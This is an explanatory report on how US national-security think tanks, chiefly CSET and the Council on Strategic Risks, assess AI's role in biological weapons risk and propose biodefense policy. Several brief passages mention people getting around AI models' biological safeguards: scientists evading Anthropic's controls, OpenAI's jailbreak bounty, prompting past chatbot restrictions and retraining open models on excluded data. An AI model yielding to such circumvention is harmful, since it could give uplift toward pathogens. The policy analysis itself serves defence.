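# US national-security think tanks on artificial intelligence and biological weapons

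## What kinds of organizations are these, and what terms do they share?

Several policy organizations in Washington, D.C. study whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes it easier to cause harm with a pathogen or toxin, and advise Congress and federal agencies on the issue. The main ones are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Council on Strategic Risks (CSR), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They cannot write regulations or pass budgets, so they try to influence the people who can by publishing reports, briefing officials and holding meetings. Specialists use the term AIxBio for the overlap between AI and the life sciences, including benefits such as new drugs and faster vaccines as well as the risks.

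### Six organizations

Journalists tend to call all six "think tanks." In Brookings' *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* (2016), James McGann reviewed scholarly attempts to define the term and concluded that there was no consensus. His own definition covers permanent institutions that produce research, analysis and advice on public policy, including those that belong to a university, party or government, but not ad hoc commissions. Think tanks differ from university departments mostly in purpose. They aim to change policy, so they publish shorter, more accessible work and promote it harder.

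Think tanks give officials more than publications. *Think Tanks and U.S. Foreign Policy* (Haass, 2002) lists five services they provide: new ideas, experts to fill government jobs, neutral places to meet, public education, and mediation between parties in conflict. Supplying experts matters more in the United States than elsewhere because each change of administration opens hundreds of mid-level and senior posts. Many of the replacements come from think tanks, and many of the departing officials go to them. Haass approved of this "revolving door," but he was not a neutral observer. He ran policy planning at the State Department when he wrote the article and had earlier been a vice-president at Brookings.

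CSET is the university center of the group. Georgetown set it up in January 2019 inside its Walsh School of Foreign Service, according to Georgetown University's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. CSET's *Our Research* describes the staff's work as data-driven and nonpartisan, and their subjects as AI, advanced computing and biotechnology. They typically publish issue briefs with endnotes. One of these, Batalis's *Anticipating Biological Risk* (2024), goes step by step through two ways biology can cause harm, deliberate misuse and laboratory accident, and matches each step with policy options that experts had already suggested. It leaves policymakers to decide which, if any, to use.

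Scientists and engineers who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in November 1945 to press for international control of atomic energy. By 1948 it had nearly 2,500 members, according to its *Our History*. In 1969 it still ran on a budget of roughly $7,000 and mostly volunteer labor. Professional analysts took over from well-known scientists during the 1980s, and since 2018 FAS has practiced what it calls policy entrepreneurship, helping outside experts turn their knowledge into proposals that government can adopt. It also serves as a fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering money for projects that lack their own legal status. Its main document on AI and biological weapons, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), summarizes a June 2025 roundtable of academic, industry and government experts that FAS held with the Future of Life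 Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

CSR is small and specialized, with 29 employees and revenue of about $6.5 million as of 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Janne Nolan, a scholar of nuclear security, played a major part in founding it in 2017, according to the Center for Climate and Security's *A Tribute to Dr. Janne E. Nolan* (2019). That center is one of CSR's institutes, and others cover strategic weapons and risks that cut across fields. CSR's staff focus much of their work on the defense establishment. In August 2019, for example, CSR and Sandia National Laboratories, one of the government's nuclear weapons laboratories, held a workshop with experts from government, universities and business on "making bioweapons obsolete," which has since become CSR's signature phrase.

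The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a private body, though it is easily mistaken for an official one. Private donors have funded it since 2014, and its members are former high-level policymakers from both parties. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that now houses the Commission, says the Commission develops recommendations through public meetings and other research. The National Blueprint for Biodefense, first issued in 2015 and rewritten in 2024, contains 36 recommendations and 185 action items. The Commission has also published a list of congressional hearings that would cover all 36 recommendations, a clear sign that it writes mainly for Congress. For general readers, it has published a graphic novel about germ warfare. The Commission fits McGann's definition awkwardly because it is a commission by name and form but has lasted more than a decade.

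The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is separate from the Commission on Biodefense. Congress created the NSCEB, and its commissioners include sitting members of Congress.

CNAS and CSIS are general institutes that cover dozens of subjects, including biology. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007 to develop national security and defense policy, and CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists preparing future national security leaders as an aim. CSIS was founded in 1962 and was part of Georgetown until 1987. It reports more than 275 full-time staff, over nine times CSR's number, and in 2026 it appointed General Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as chief executive. Institutes of this size can take up a topic when policymakers in Washington become interested in it. The CSIS working group that produced *Protecting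 Americans from Biological Threats* started in the fall of 2025. It examined numerous earlier biodefense reviews and drew from them a short list of things the government could do soon.

| Organization | Kind of body | Founded | Home institution | Main product on this subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | University research center | 2019 | Georgetown University | Issue briefs that set out policy options |
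| CSR | Small specialist nonprofit | 2017 | None | Workshops and reports on making biological weapons obsolete |
| FAS | Scientists' membership body turned policy organization | 1945 | None | Policy proposals and a 2026 roundtable report |
| Commission on Biodefense | Panel of former officials | 2014 | Atlantic Council | National Blueprint for Biodefense (2015, 2024) |
| CNAS | General national security institute | 2007 | None | A 2024 report on AI and biological risk |
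| CSIS | General foreign policy and security institute | 1962 | None (Georgetown until 1987) | Working-group recommendations on biodefense |

Most of these publications synthesize existing work. Their writers read, convene experts and sort other people's proposals, and they generally rely on trials run by others for laboratory evidence. When CSET and CSIS both draw on existing biodefense recommendations and endorse the same one, their agreement may deserve less weight than two independent findings would, because both may be repeating the same idea.

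### Why the subject reached Washington

Biological attack became a domestic political issue in the fall of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores went to news organizations and two US senators and killed five people. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory. COVID-19 then killed more than a million Americans, and whether the virus escaped from a laboratory is still disputed. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could get a fluent answer to a biology question, and officials who already worried about pathogens began to ask who might be using it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense held a public meeting on AI on June 4, 2026, and afterward made it the sixteenth technology priority in its Apollo Program for Biodefense, a plan for federal investment in defensive technology. Neither the anthrax letters nor the pandemic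 involved AI. Batalis stresses that pathogens and toxins can already do harm without it, so she wants safeguards that work whatever the source of the threat.

### The vocabulary

The debate involves two kinds of AI system, and conflating them causes much confusion. A large language model (LLM) is a general-purpose system that learns from text, such as the model behind a chatbot. Someone whose bread will not rise can describe the problem to it and get an explanation in ordinary words. A biological design tool (BDT) is an AI model that learns from biological data, such as protein sequences, and predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other molecules. A detergent maker might use one to look for an enzyme that still removes stains in cold water. The tool produces a candidate molecule but no advice, and a chemist then has to make the molecule and test it.

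The Commission makes the same distinction in the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), between LLMs that offer technical guidance and design tools that produce new proteins or predict the effects of genetic changes. The distinction is less clear in practice. Analysts at Congress's research office write of AI used "in conjunction with" biological design tools, as if the tools were not AI, and some design software does predate modern AI. A person can also use a design tool through an LLM, since chatbots can operate other software.

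Lowering the floor means letting less skilled people cause harm, and raising the ceiling means letting skilled actors cause worse harm than they could before. In photography, automatic focus lowered the floor by letting people who knew nothing about lenses take sharp pictures, while the space telescope raised the ceiling by letting astronomers photograph things nobody had ever seen. Writers usually associate LLMs with the floor and design tools with the ceiling. That is a reasonable first approximation, though an LLM that helps an expert work faster doesn't fit either category well.

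The same document can raise both worries. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit outside the six, reports on a fictional-pandemic exercise that found AIxBio is both eroding the barriers to bioweapons development and raising the ceiling of possible harm. CNAS (2024) separated the two, treating nonstate groups that might obtain biological agents more quickly as the most pressing concern and new kinds of weapons for states as speculative.

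Uplift is the measurable increase in what a person can do with an AI system over what the same person could do without it. A chatbot may answer a question perfectly and still provide almost no uplift if a library book or a video would have answered it too. Batalis observes that much of the scientific information chatbots offer is already widely available. The organizations disagree about how much uplift the trials have found.

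Biosafety is the prevention of laboratory accidents, for example with gloves and air filters. Biosecurity is the prevention of theft or misuse of biology, for example by locking a freezer. Biodefense is a state's preparation against biological threats of any origin, such as keeping a national vaccine reserve. Vaccines, drugs and diagnostics for use against a biological threat are called medical countermeasures. "Risk" is less clearly defined than these terms. Batalis complains that officials constantly cite biological risk without any shared account of which outcomes count as concerning, which makes it hard to design or test safeguards.

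Several terms describe ways to discourage an attack or limit its damage. Biosurveillance means monitoring people, animals, plants and the environment for early signs of an outbreak or attack, for example by testing city wastewater for a virus. Attribution means establishing whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who caused it. Batalis treats both as deterrents, because people may be less likely to attempt an attack if they expect to fail or be caught. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which means making an attack likely to fail, from the older method of threatening punishment, which relies on catching the culprit. CSR in particular has built its program on denial.

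Nucleic acid synthesis screening means checking orders for custom-made DNA and RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger before a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. Screeners look for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Managed access limits a sensitive AI capability to vetted users. CSET has cited GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos, two capable models to which their developers restrict access, as recent examples. Defense in depth means using several such measures in sequence, so that if one fails, the others can still work.

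### The rules in force

The United States has no single law on biosafety and biosecurity. The closest equivalent is the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service run jointly. Anyone in the country who possesses, uses or transfers a listed high-risk pathogen or toxin must register, regardless of who funds the work. Beyond this program, there is no overarching federal law with enforceable legal penalties, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, a nonpartisan office that works for Congress, updated on November 16, 2026.

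Most other oversight depends on federal research funding. The National Institutes of Health, for example, direct local biosafety committees to review experiments with recombinant or synthetic DNA before they begin. Other standards, such as the government's widely used laboratory biosafety manual, are guidance and are not binding on their own. Batalis concluded in 2024 that research without federal funding falls outside most of the rules and that the government often has no way to know about it. A privately funded laboratory that works with an organism that is not on the select agent list has few federal biosafety obligations.

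The rules for government-funded work have changed since she wrote. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on stopping high-risk life sciences research, following an executive order requiring its science office to revise or replace the 2024 rules on dangerous pathogen experiments. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new policy affects AI only indirectly. It applies when researchers plan to create or modify an agent in a way that counts as dangerous gain of function, even if the idea came from computer modeling. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including developing models that could design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern, such as a country of concern, is involved. A policy of November 5, 2026 on screening DNA orders also works through federal funding, and mainly imposes duties on suppliers and their customers rather than on AI developers.

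Congress has not given any agency broad authority over AI development, in general or for biology. For now, AI companies largely set their own limits on what their models will do for a would-be attacker. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework for assessing and reducing several kinds of risk, including biological ones, and it has offered up to $50,000 to people who can find a universal way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments require developers to test for catastrophic risks and answer to a public agency. In September, it reported that some users, who were working scientists, had got around its biological safeguards, including controls meant to keep out people in certain regions. Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm.

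## How does CSET assess AI's part in biological risk?

CSET's biotechnology staff start from the premise that an AI company's limits on its own models, however strict, affect only one stage of a biological attack. They set out everything a person would have to do to cause harm with a pathogen or toxin, then ask where AI makes a difference.

CSET began working on biology after AI. An older description of the center, still on the citation-tracking service Altmetric, mentions AI and advanced computing but not biotechnology. By 2023 CSET staff were publishing on vaccine manufacturing and on language models in drug discovery and genetics, and a senior fellow, Anna Puglisi, was commenting on China's biotechnology industry. The program is still small, with three people listed on CSET's *Bio-Risk* page: Steph Batalis, the analyst Vikram Venkatram and the data scientist Katherine Quinn. Batalis has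 written most of the work on AI and weapons. According to her CSET profile, she holds a doctorate in biochemistry and molecular biology and worked at the North Carolina Biotechnology Center before joining. She has also written about the measles outbreak, cuts to federal research funding and apprenticeships in drug manufacturing, which may help explain why she treats AI as one of several pressures on the country's biological defenses.

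### The 2023 explainer

In late 2023, Batalis's *AI and Biorisk* divided the people who might cause harm into scientific novices and experts, and the tools into chatbots and biological design tools. Its assessment of the risk differed for each pairing of person and tool.

A novice could already learn basic biology from high-school courses, student competitions, training programs for drug-factory workers and free videos. A chatbot mainly added convenience. It could explain jargon and gather scattered material, and Batalis acknowledged that this might help novices find harmful information faster or make them more likely to find it. But nobody checked the answers for accuracy, and she thought a lack of laboratory experience would still stop many beginners. She also warned that people who had assumed biological weapons were beyond them might try to make one because they believed a chatbot had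 lowered the barrier, whether or not it had.

Experts gained little from chatbots except speed on routine tasks. Design tools offered them more, because software can find patterns in large datasets that a person would miss. Batalis expected these tools to matter most for agents that do not exist in nature, but their predictions often fail in living organisms. She compared this with drug development, where more than 90 percent of candidates fail in human trials after promising laboratory results.

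In 2023, beginners could not use design tools, because running one took training in both biology and programming. Batalis wrote that this would change if a chatbot could turn a plain request into instructions for the design tool and turn the results into plain language. Chatbots at the time could do this for some tasks but could not guide a beginner through the whole process.

Batalis advised policymakers to decide which user and which tool worried them before writing a rule. Conditions on federal grants, for example, can make funded laboratories safer, but they are unlikely to stop a lone attacker who never applies for a grant. NSCEB (2024), a white paper on AIxBio risks from the commission that Congress created, reused material from the explainer. Batalis analyzed only the tools of fall 2023 and made no forecast about later ones.

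### Two pathways and eight steps

A year later, Batalis's *Anticipating Biological Risk* extended the analysis to accidents. It follows an attacker and a legitimate scientist through much the same stages. In the planning and design phase, each forms an idea and plans how to carry it out. In the physical execution phase, each gathers materials and does laboratory work. The pathogen or toxin may then reach people if the attacker releases it or the scientist's containment fails. AI specialists often call the boundary between the phases the digital-to-physical transition.

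The table lists the safeguards that Batalis attached to each stage.

| Phase | Step or outcome | Who passes through it | Policy options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Idea or hypothesis | Both | Better biosurveillance and attribution, to discourage attackers |
| Planning and design | Research planning | Both | Safeguards on AI models; safety and security training for researchers |
| Planning and design | Funding | Scientist | Safety and reporting conditions on grants |
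| Physical execution | Materials | Both | Tracking or restricting sensitive materials, including screening of DNA orders |
| Physical execution | Laboratory work | Both | Customer checks and security standards at outside laboratory services |
| Physical execution | Release | Both | Intelligence and policing against attackers; stronger biosafety in laboratories |
| Physical execution | Spread | Both | Early detection, diagnostics, medical countermeasures, public health capacity |
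| Physical execution | Published findings | Scientist | Shared norms for publishing results that others could misuse |

Safeguards on AI models take up half of one row in the brief's table. By Batalis's account, a government that regulated only AI companies would leave most of the path to biological harm unaddressed. AI appears elsewhere in the brief, sometimes as a defensive tool. Batalis describes a federal research program that used algorithms to predict whether a DNA sequence is harmful, which could help companies screen DNA orders, and she suggests using AI to spot outbreaks and speed vaccine design.

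Before releasing an AI model, developers could learn biosecurity principles, keep some data out of training, restrict what a chatbot will discuss and test the model. After release, they could control access, monitor requests and collect reports of harm. Batalis finds problems with nearly all of these measures. A committed user can get around a chatbot's restrictions through prompting, and anyone with a copy of an open model can retrain it on the excluded data. She still thinks restrictions are worth having, because an early exercise in which testers planned a hypothetical attack indicated that getting past them took extra time and effort, which might lead a less determined person to give up.

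Biological design tools are harder to restrict than chatbots. A company can stop its chatbot from discussing past biological attacks with little effect on ordinary users. But drug researchers and attackers would both want a design tool for its ability to model and alter biological systems, so a restriction that blocks attackers may also block researchers. Many of these tools come from university groups that publish their code on principle and can't afford to host it on a website with controlled access. According to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, only 3 percent of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025.

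Several of the options require suppliers to check that a customer is real, has suitable credentials and has a legitimate use for a restricted model, a DNA order or time in a remote laboratory. Each check takes time and money, partly because there are many research institutions, new companies may be unknown, and scientists change jobs often. Batalis and Venkatram returned to the problem in an April 2025 op-ed, *How to stop bioterrorists from buying dangerous DNA*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on nuclear and other global dangers. In a passage that Argentina's defense university, UNDEF, reproduced in *Cómo impedir que los bioterroristas compren ADN peligroso*, they called the judgment of whether a legitimate researcher is "good enough to receive a sequence of concern" subjective, and predicted that it would get harder as the list of such sequences grows. This subjectivity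 would probably affect a small laboratory in a poor country before a well-known university.

### What the mapping turned up

One of Batalis's four findings from the exercise is that some safeguards work against both misuse and accidents while others work against only one, so a rule should state whether it targets misuse, accidents or both. A law enforcement tip line, for example, may help catch misuse but does not prevent an accident such as a torn glove. Batalis also finds that responsibility for biosafety, biosecurity and biodefense is spread over many agencies that coordinate poorly. Her proposed remedies include a single national intelligence manager for biological threats.

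The finding that matters most in practice is the gap in oversight of privately funded research. The rules on DNA orders had the same gap. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* points out that the 2024 framework required recipients of federal research funds to buy from companies that screen, but only "encouraged" others to follow it. A company could decline to screen and lose only its federally funded customers. Batalis's objection also applies to the documents that replaced the ones she criticized, since they too work mainly through federal funding.

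Her remaining finding is that a concerning outcome has no standard definition. As of October 2024, AI developers had no standard guidelines on what counted as a biological risk, which factors made it worse or what to report. Two companies could test similar models against different criteria and both announce that their product had passed. Writing a definition is also scientifically difficult, because the danger of a sequence depends on how someone uses it and the function of many sequences is unknown.

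A list of concerning outcomes would omit agents that nobody has yet thought of, and a careful attacker could work around it. Batalis accepts that lists in general have these faults but argues that an incomplete one still lowers the risk compared with no oversight. A very detailed public list might also draw attention to the worst possibilities, a risk she discusses in relation to scientific papers. That is a reason to keep some of the detail confidential, but it does not refute her main complaint.

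In the brief, Batalis does not estimate the cost or effect of any option or rank the options, a gap that matters to anyone with a budget. She says she covers only human pathogens and toxins, which leaves out diseases of crops and livestock. In December 2024, soon after the brief appeared, CSET submitted a comment to the US AI Safety Institute, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, in which Batalis and Venkatram pointed the agency to the toolkit as an answer to many of its questions.

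### Does the "already available" argument still hold?

Batalis's whole approach rests on the view, which she expressed in December 2024, that much of what chatbots offer is already widely available. If chatbots add little, it makes sense to spread effort along the path instead of concentrating on AI companies. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from the same month, similarly found many existing studies speculative and concluded that the models then available posed no immediate risk.

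The claim is still true of information, which remains available in textbooks, papers and videos. But by 2026 a model could do more than supply facts. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a series of steps on its own and uses other programs as it goes, can at least try to operate software and suggest what went wrong in a particular person's failed experiment, which textbooks and videos cannot do. Such an agent comes close to the interpreter that Batalis said in 2023 would bring design tools within a beginner's reach. In 2024 she noted that language models had already controlled automated equipment for making chemicals. She considered the worry less realistic for biology, which involves more kinds of steps and requires keeping cells alive. Better answers from a chatbot do not remove that physical barrier, though automated laboratories might lower it.

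Experiments disagree about how far the change has gone. The *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, published by the biotechnology magazine GEN, describes the evidence on present-day threats as "genuinely mixed" but the trend as hard to dispute. The signatories are promoting a policy, which makes their concession that the evidence is mixed more credible.

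The conduct of AI companies is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. According to CSET, Batalis commented for a *TIME* article on restricted models such as GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos, whose developers fear misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A company has little reason to restrict a model that only repeats publicly available information. But it might do so to avoid blame, and some of the restrictions have more to do with hacking than with pathogens.

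So the 2024 remark no longer answers policymakers' question in 2026, which is whether a model can guide someone through work that used to require training. Batalis's recommendations don't depend on that remark. If AI has made planning easier, DNA screening, checks at laboratory services and fast detection of outbreaks become more important, and the toolkit already includes all three. The lack of a ranking is a bigger problem, because a senator who accepts that the planning barrier has weakened cannot learn from the brief which of the other barriers to strengthen first.

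Batalis and Venkatram have kept to the layered approach since then. Their second op-ed in the *Bulletin*, *Use all the tools of the trade* (2025), called that December for stronger safeguards that can adapt as biotechnology and AI change. The *TIME* article also considered who should govern access to restricted models, which Batalis's brief had left open when it listed access controls as an option. In August 2026 she commented in the *Washington Post*'s *AI & Tech Brief* (2026) on AI-generated viruses. Such viruses could help with vaccines and treatments for antibiotic-resistant bacteria, but the same methods raise the fear that someone will design a dangerous human pathogen. In her 2023 scheme, this is the case of an expert using a design tool, where she already thought AI could matter most and where the public availability of existing information is least reassuring.

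### Counting the research

CSET also has a large database of scientific publications and people who know how to search it, which most of the other organizations lack. CSET's staff have used the database to study what biologists do with AI and how common risky pathogen research is.

CSET's *Exploring AI Methods in Biology Research*, posted in April 2025, covers ten subfields that Batalis, Catherine Aiken and James Dunham chose with experts from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy that funds biomedical science. Software estimated which papers in those fields involved AI and extracted the tasks and methods mentioned in their titles and abstracts. The search found more than 29,000 papers published since 2010. The most common tasks were classification (sorting biological data into groups), diagnosis, and segmentation (dividing an image, such as a medical scan, into its parts). Convolutional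 neural networks, a kind of model well suited to images, were rare between 2010 and 2014 and then became the most common method. The team also narrowed thousands of clusters of related papers to roughly 100 that were growing fast and used AI heavily, and found the same steady work on old problems, such as detecting blood diseases in microscope images.

The count helps correct headlines about designed superbugs, but it is not evidence that misuse is rare. A scientist who asks a chatbot for help with an experiment would seldom mention it in an abstract, and an attacker would publish nothing. The ten subfields do not include virology, and the data stop in 2024. Tasks and methods are also counted separately, so the figures cannot show which method researchers used for which task.

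The earlier study, *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023), covers gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, and loss-of-function research, which weakens a pathogen and has produced many vaccines. The rules on such experiments matter for AI because they apply when someone tries to make what a computer has designed. The researchers started with PubMed, a public database of about 37 million biomedical citations, and trained a classifier on 201 rules of thumb. For example, "recombinant" in the text counted in a paper's favor, and "human trial" counted against it. The classifier picked out about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022, and specialists then read a sample of 488.

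Researchers at US institutions contributed to about 53 percent of the papers and researchers at Chinese institutions to about 21 percent. Nearly twice as many studies weakened a pathogen as strengthened one, 29 percent did both, and about 24 percent concerned vaccines. Scientists often can't tell in advance which result they will get, so a ban on gain-of-function work would also stop much harmless and useful research. The team also found that 21 percent of the papers used a basic method that requires no gene-editing technology or custom DNA, so controls on those products would not affect such work. This is a reason to want other safeguards alongside DNA screening, a popular proposal in the AIxBio debate.

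*Nature* covered the study under the headline *First global survey reveals who is doing 'gain of function' research* (2023), which suggests more precision than the method allows. In the team's tests, the classifier found 80 percent of the relevant papers, but only 58 percent of the papers it selected were relevant. Schuerger and colleagues describe the 7,000 in one place as papers that the classifier surfaced and in another as an estimate of papers that fit their definition. If 7,000 is the raw output, about 4,000 of those papers would be relevant and the classifier would have missed roughly another 1,000, so the true total would be closer to 5,000. The search covered only English-language publications, and companies often don't publish their research. An accompanying survey of scientists drew 14 responses, a rate of about 4 percent, and is too small to represent the field.

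The total also includes work on every kind of pathogen, and most of it is very different from the experiments that alarm Congress. Of the papers that the specialists read, 58 percent involved pathogens for which federal guidance recommends only the second of four biosafety levels, and fewer than 1 percent involved pathogens at the highest level. In a later paper, *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), Gene Godbold and colleagues examined the roughly 20,000 PubMed papers that use the phrase "gain of function" in their title or abstract and found that only 15 describe experiments meeting the federal criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research.

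Neither number measures the danger. Many geneticists use the phrase for work that involves no infectious microbe, and a search for it misses most dangerous experiments because they do not carry the label. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found broad agreement that the riskiest of this research endangers safety and security, but no such agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. CSET's 24 percent is the share of papers that set out to develop or test a vaccine, and many of those studies weakened a pathogen rather than strengthening it.

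## What does the Council on Strategic Risks mean by making biological weapons obsolete?

By making biological weapons "obsolete," leaders of the Council on Strategic Risks (CSR) mean making them pointless rather than impossible. They argue that if a country can detect, identify and stop a pathogen quickly enough after it reaches people, a government considering biological weapons will decide they aren't worth the trouble. They concentrate on this last stage of an attack, whereas CSET describes safeguards along the whole path without saying which deserves the most money.

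### From climate to pathogens

Francesco Femia and Caitlin Werrell founded CSR, according to Longterm Wiki, and climate is still one of its main subjects. Its Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons handles biological weapons and looks for ways to reduce the threat from such weapons, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at The Council on Strategic Risks*. The staff connect these subjects through a principle they call the "Responsibility to Prepare and Prevent," which holds that people today have a duty to act early because they face unprecedented risks but can also foresee them unusually well. Longterm Wiki's *The Council on Strategic Risks Offers Recommendations for the Next U.S. Administration* records that in October 2020 CSR proposed that the next president adopt a single White House strategy for biological, climate and nuclear threats.

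Christine Parthemore, CSR's chief executive, also leads the Nolan Center. She and Andy Weber, a senior fellow, wrote most of its best-known work on biological weapons. Both used to work in the Pentagon office that handles nuclear, chemical and biological defense, and most of their proposals are for the Pentagon.

The biological program took shape at the August 2019 workshop with Sandia. The guests included Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize the next year for the gene-editing method CRISPR; Robert Kadlec, then the health department's head of preparedness; and Jason Matheny, who had founded CSET earlier that year. The organizers promised not to attribute remarks to individuals and did not seek consensus. Singh, Parthemore and Weber (2020) argued in *Making Bioweapons Obsolete* that the goal was realistic, citing a stockpile of smallpox vaccine large enough for every American and the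 first Ebola vaccine, which they doubted would exist without the government's biodefense programs. Both examples are good evidence that a country can prepare for a known pathogen, but they don't show that anyone gave up a weapon as a result.

CSR and Sandia issued a second joint report during the COVID-19 pandemic. A release carried by the news site YubaNet called on the nation's leaders to make COVID-19 the last pandemic of its scale and to make deliberate biological threats ineffective.

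### The argument

*A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons* (Parthemore and Weber, September 2021) gives the fullest version of the case. It starts from the attacker's motive. Someone who chooses a biological weapon takes risks to get an effect, such as mass death or a crippled army, and denial takes away that effect. An article in War on the Rocks, an online national-security magazine, traces the distinction between denial and punishment to nuclear strategy in the 1960s.

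How much harm a pathogen does depends partly on how the affected country responds. A country can isolate and treat the sick if it spots an outbreak after a handful of cases, but it has fewer choices after thousands. The defender therefore has some control over how well a biological weapon works, even without knowing who has one.

Parthemore and Weber then claim that technology has made a strong response possible. The sequence they describe begins with early warning. Laboratories read the genetic material in samples from patients or wastewater, with help from machine learning, and identify the pathogen. That information lets companies develop tests, then drugs and vaccines. Meanwhile, commanders give troops protective equipment and any treatment already known to work, and keep them on base. The evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when South Korea developed one test in two weeks. One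 American vaccine candidate was ready for clinical trials in just over a month, and the whole process through approval took about 11 months instead of the usual decade or more. The speed came partly from platform technologies, production methods that manufacturers can reuse for many diseases by changing one component.

An attacker also has to know about these defenses, or they will limit the damage without discouraging the attack. Parthemore and Weber therefore want the Pentagon to state deterrence as a goal and hold public exercises. Their model is Able Response, a series of exercises that the United States and South Korea ran between 2011 and 2015 to protect people and to make North Korea doubt that an attack would be worthwhile.

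The evidence for these steps is uneven. The pandemic showed that scientists can produce tests and vaccines far faster than before. It offers no evidence on whether this discourages attackers, because nobody knows which attacks governments have considered and dropped. Parthemore and Weber also concede that the strategy would be credible only if Americans and their leaders united against biological threats, and they blame the country's poor use of its technology in 2020 largely on politics. That condition is demanding, because an adversary who watched the fights over masks and vaccines could reasonably doubt that Americans would cooperate in the next emergency, however good their laboratories were.

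### Treaties, secrecy and nuclear threats

Arms control targets a government's decision to have a weapon at all. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans these weapons but has no inspectors to check compliance. By 2021 the State Department had concluded that Russia and North Korea had offensive programs, and it had concerns about China and Iran. Denial is meant to work even when a government breaks a treaty. CSR also wants to keep treaties. Participants in the 2019 workshop called for stronger international norms and for efforts modeled on Cooperative Threat Reduction, the US program that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons.

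Restricting knowledge and materials, the approach behind safeguards on AI models, is hard to rely on against a government because many states have plenty of money and the same research serves medicine and weapons, according to NTI's introduction to the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton, 2024). The collection therefore concentrates on what makes a government want such weapons, a question that scholars have studied far less for biology than for nuclear arms. CSR's approach belongs to this line of work. But Parthemore and Weber also list keeping dangerous materials out of the wrong hands among the activities that support denial, so CSR differs from CSET largely in emphasis.

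CSR disagrees more sharply with American nuclear policy. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement on the subject, described nuclear forces as a hedge against biological and other threats. *The US must separate nuclear deterrence from biological weapons* (Defense News, 2021), by Parthemore and Weber, called for an end to this role. They doubted that an enemy would believe a threat of nuclear retaliation for a biological attack. They also thought the policy dangerous, because a president might have to decide on a nuclear strike without knowing whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. Nearly two years into the COVID-19 pandemic, US intelligence agencies still could not say with high certainty where the virus came from, while China, Iran and Russia were accusing the United States of creating it.

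Parthemore and Weber wanted President Biden to declare that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter or respond to a nuclear attack. They would keep the threat of conventional retaliation, so their strategy combines denial with some punishment. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* supports the same position on the ground that protective measures can limit a biological attack but nothing can remedy a nuclear one. The Biden administration considered a sole-purpose policy but rejected it in its 2022 review.

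### What CSR asks of the Pentagon

CSR's main budget request is for the Chemical and Biological Defense Program, which develops detectors, protective gear, vaccines and treatments for the military. The program's funding peaked at $2.2 billion in 2006 and had fallen below $1.4 billion by 2021, according to Defense News' *After COVID, are billions in biodefense needed to deter adversaries?* (2021). CSR asked for at least $2 billion the next year and then $6.5 to $7 billion a year, which is about five times the 2021 level but still less than 1 percent of the defense budget. It wanted the money to go to treatments based on genetic material, like the most effective COVID-19 vaccines, and to portable equipment that can identify any pathogen from its genes. It also asked for annual rapid-response drills.

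Parthemore and Weber also argued for the Biological Threat Reduction Program, through which the Pentagon helps other countries detect and control dangerous diseases. This work helped identify the first COVID-19 case outside China. In April 2021 the White House told the Pentagon to prioritize such work, but the department's first budget under Biden cut the program by nearly 45 percent. The two asked the department to restore the money and to write deterrence by denial into its strategies and the mission statements of its programs.

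The government did some of what CSR wanted. The Pentagon's 2023 Biodefense Posture Review created a Biodefense Council, according to speakers at the CSIS event *The Department of Defense's Newly Released Biodefense Posture Review*. Defense One's *As DOD steps up response to bioweapon threat, China plays complicated role* (2023) reported that the Pentagon was also seeking $812 million to prepare for biological emergencies and deter adversaries. That is roughly an eighth of the annual sum CSR had proposed, although the two figures may not cover the same programs. CSR's *Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (2023) credited the government with requiring annual exercises on biological risks and beginning a shift toward pathogen-agnostic defenses, which work without advance knowledge of the germ.

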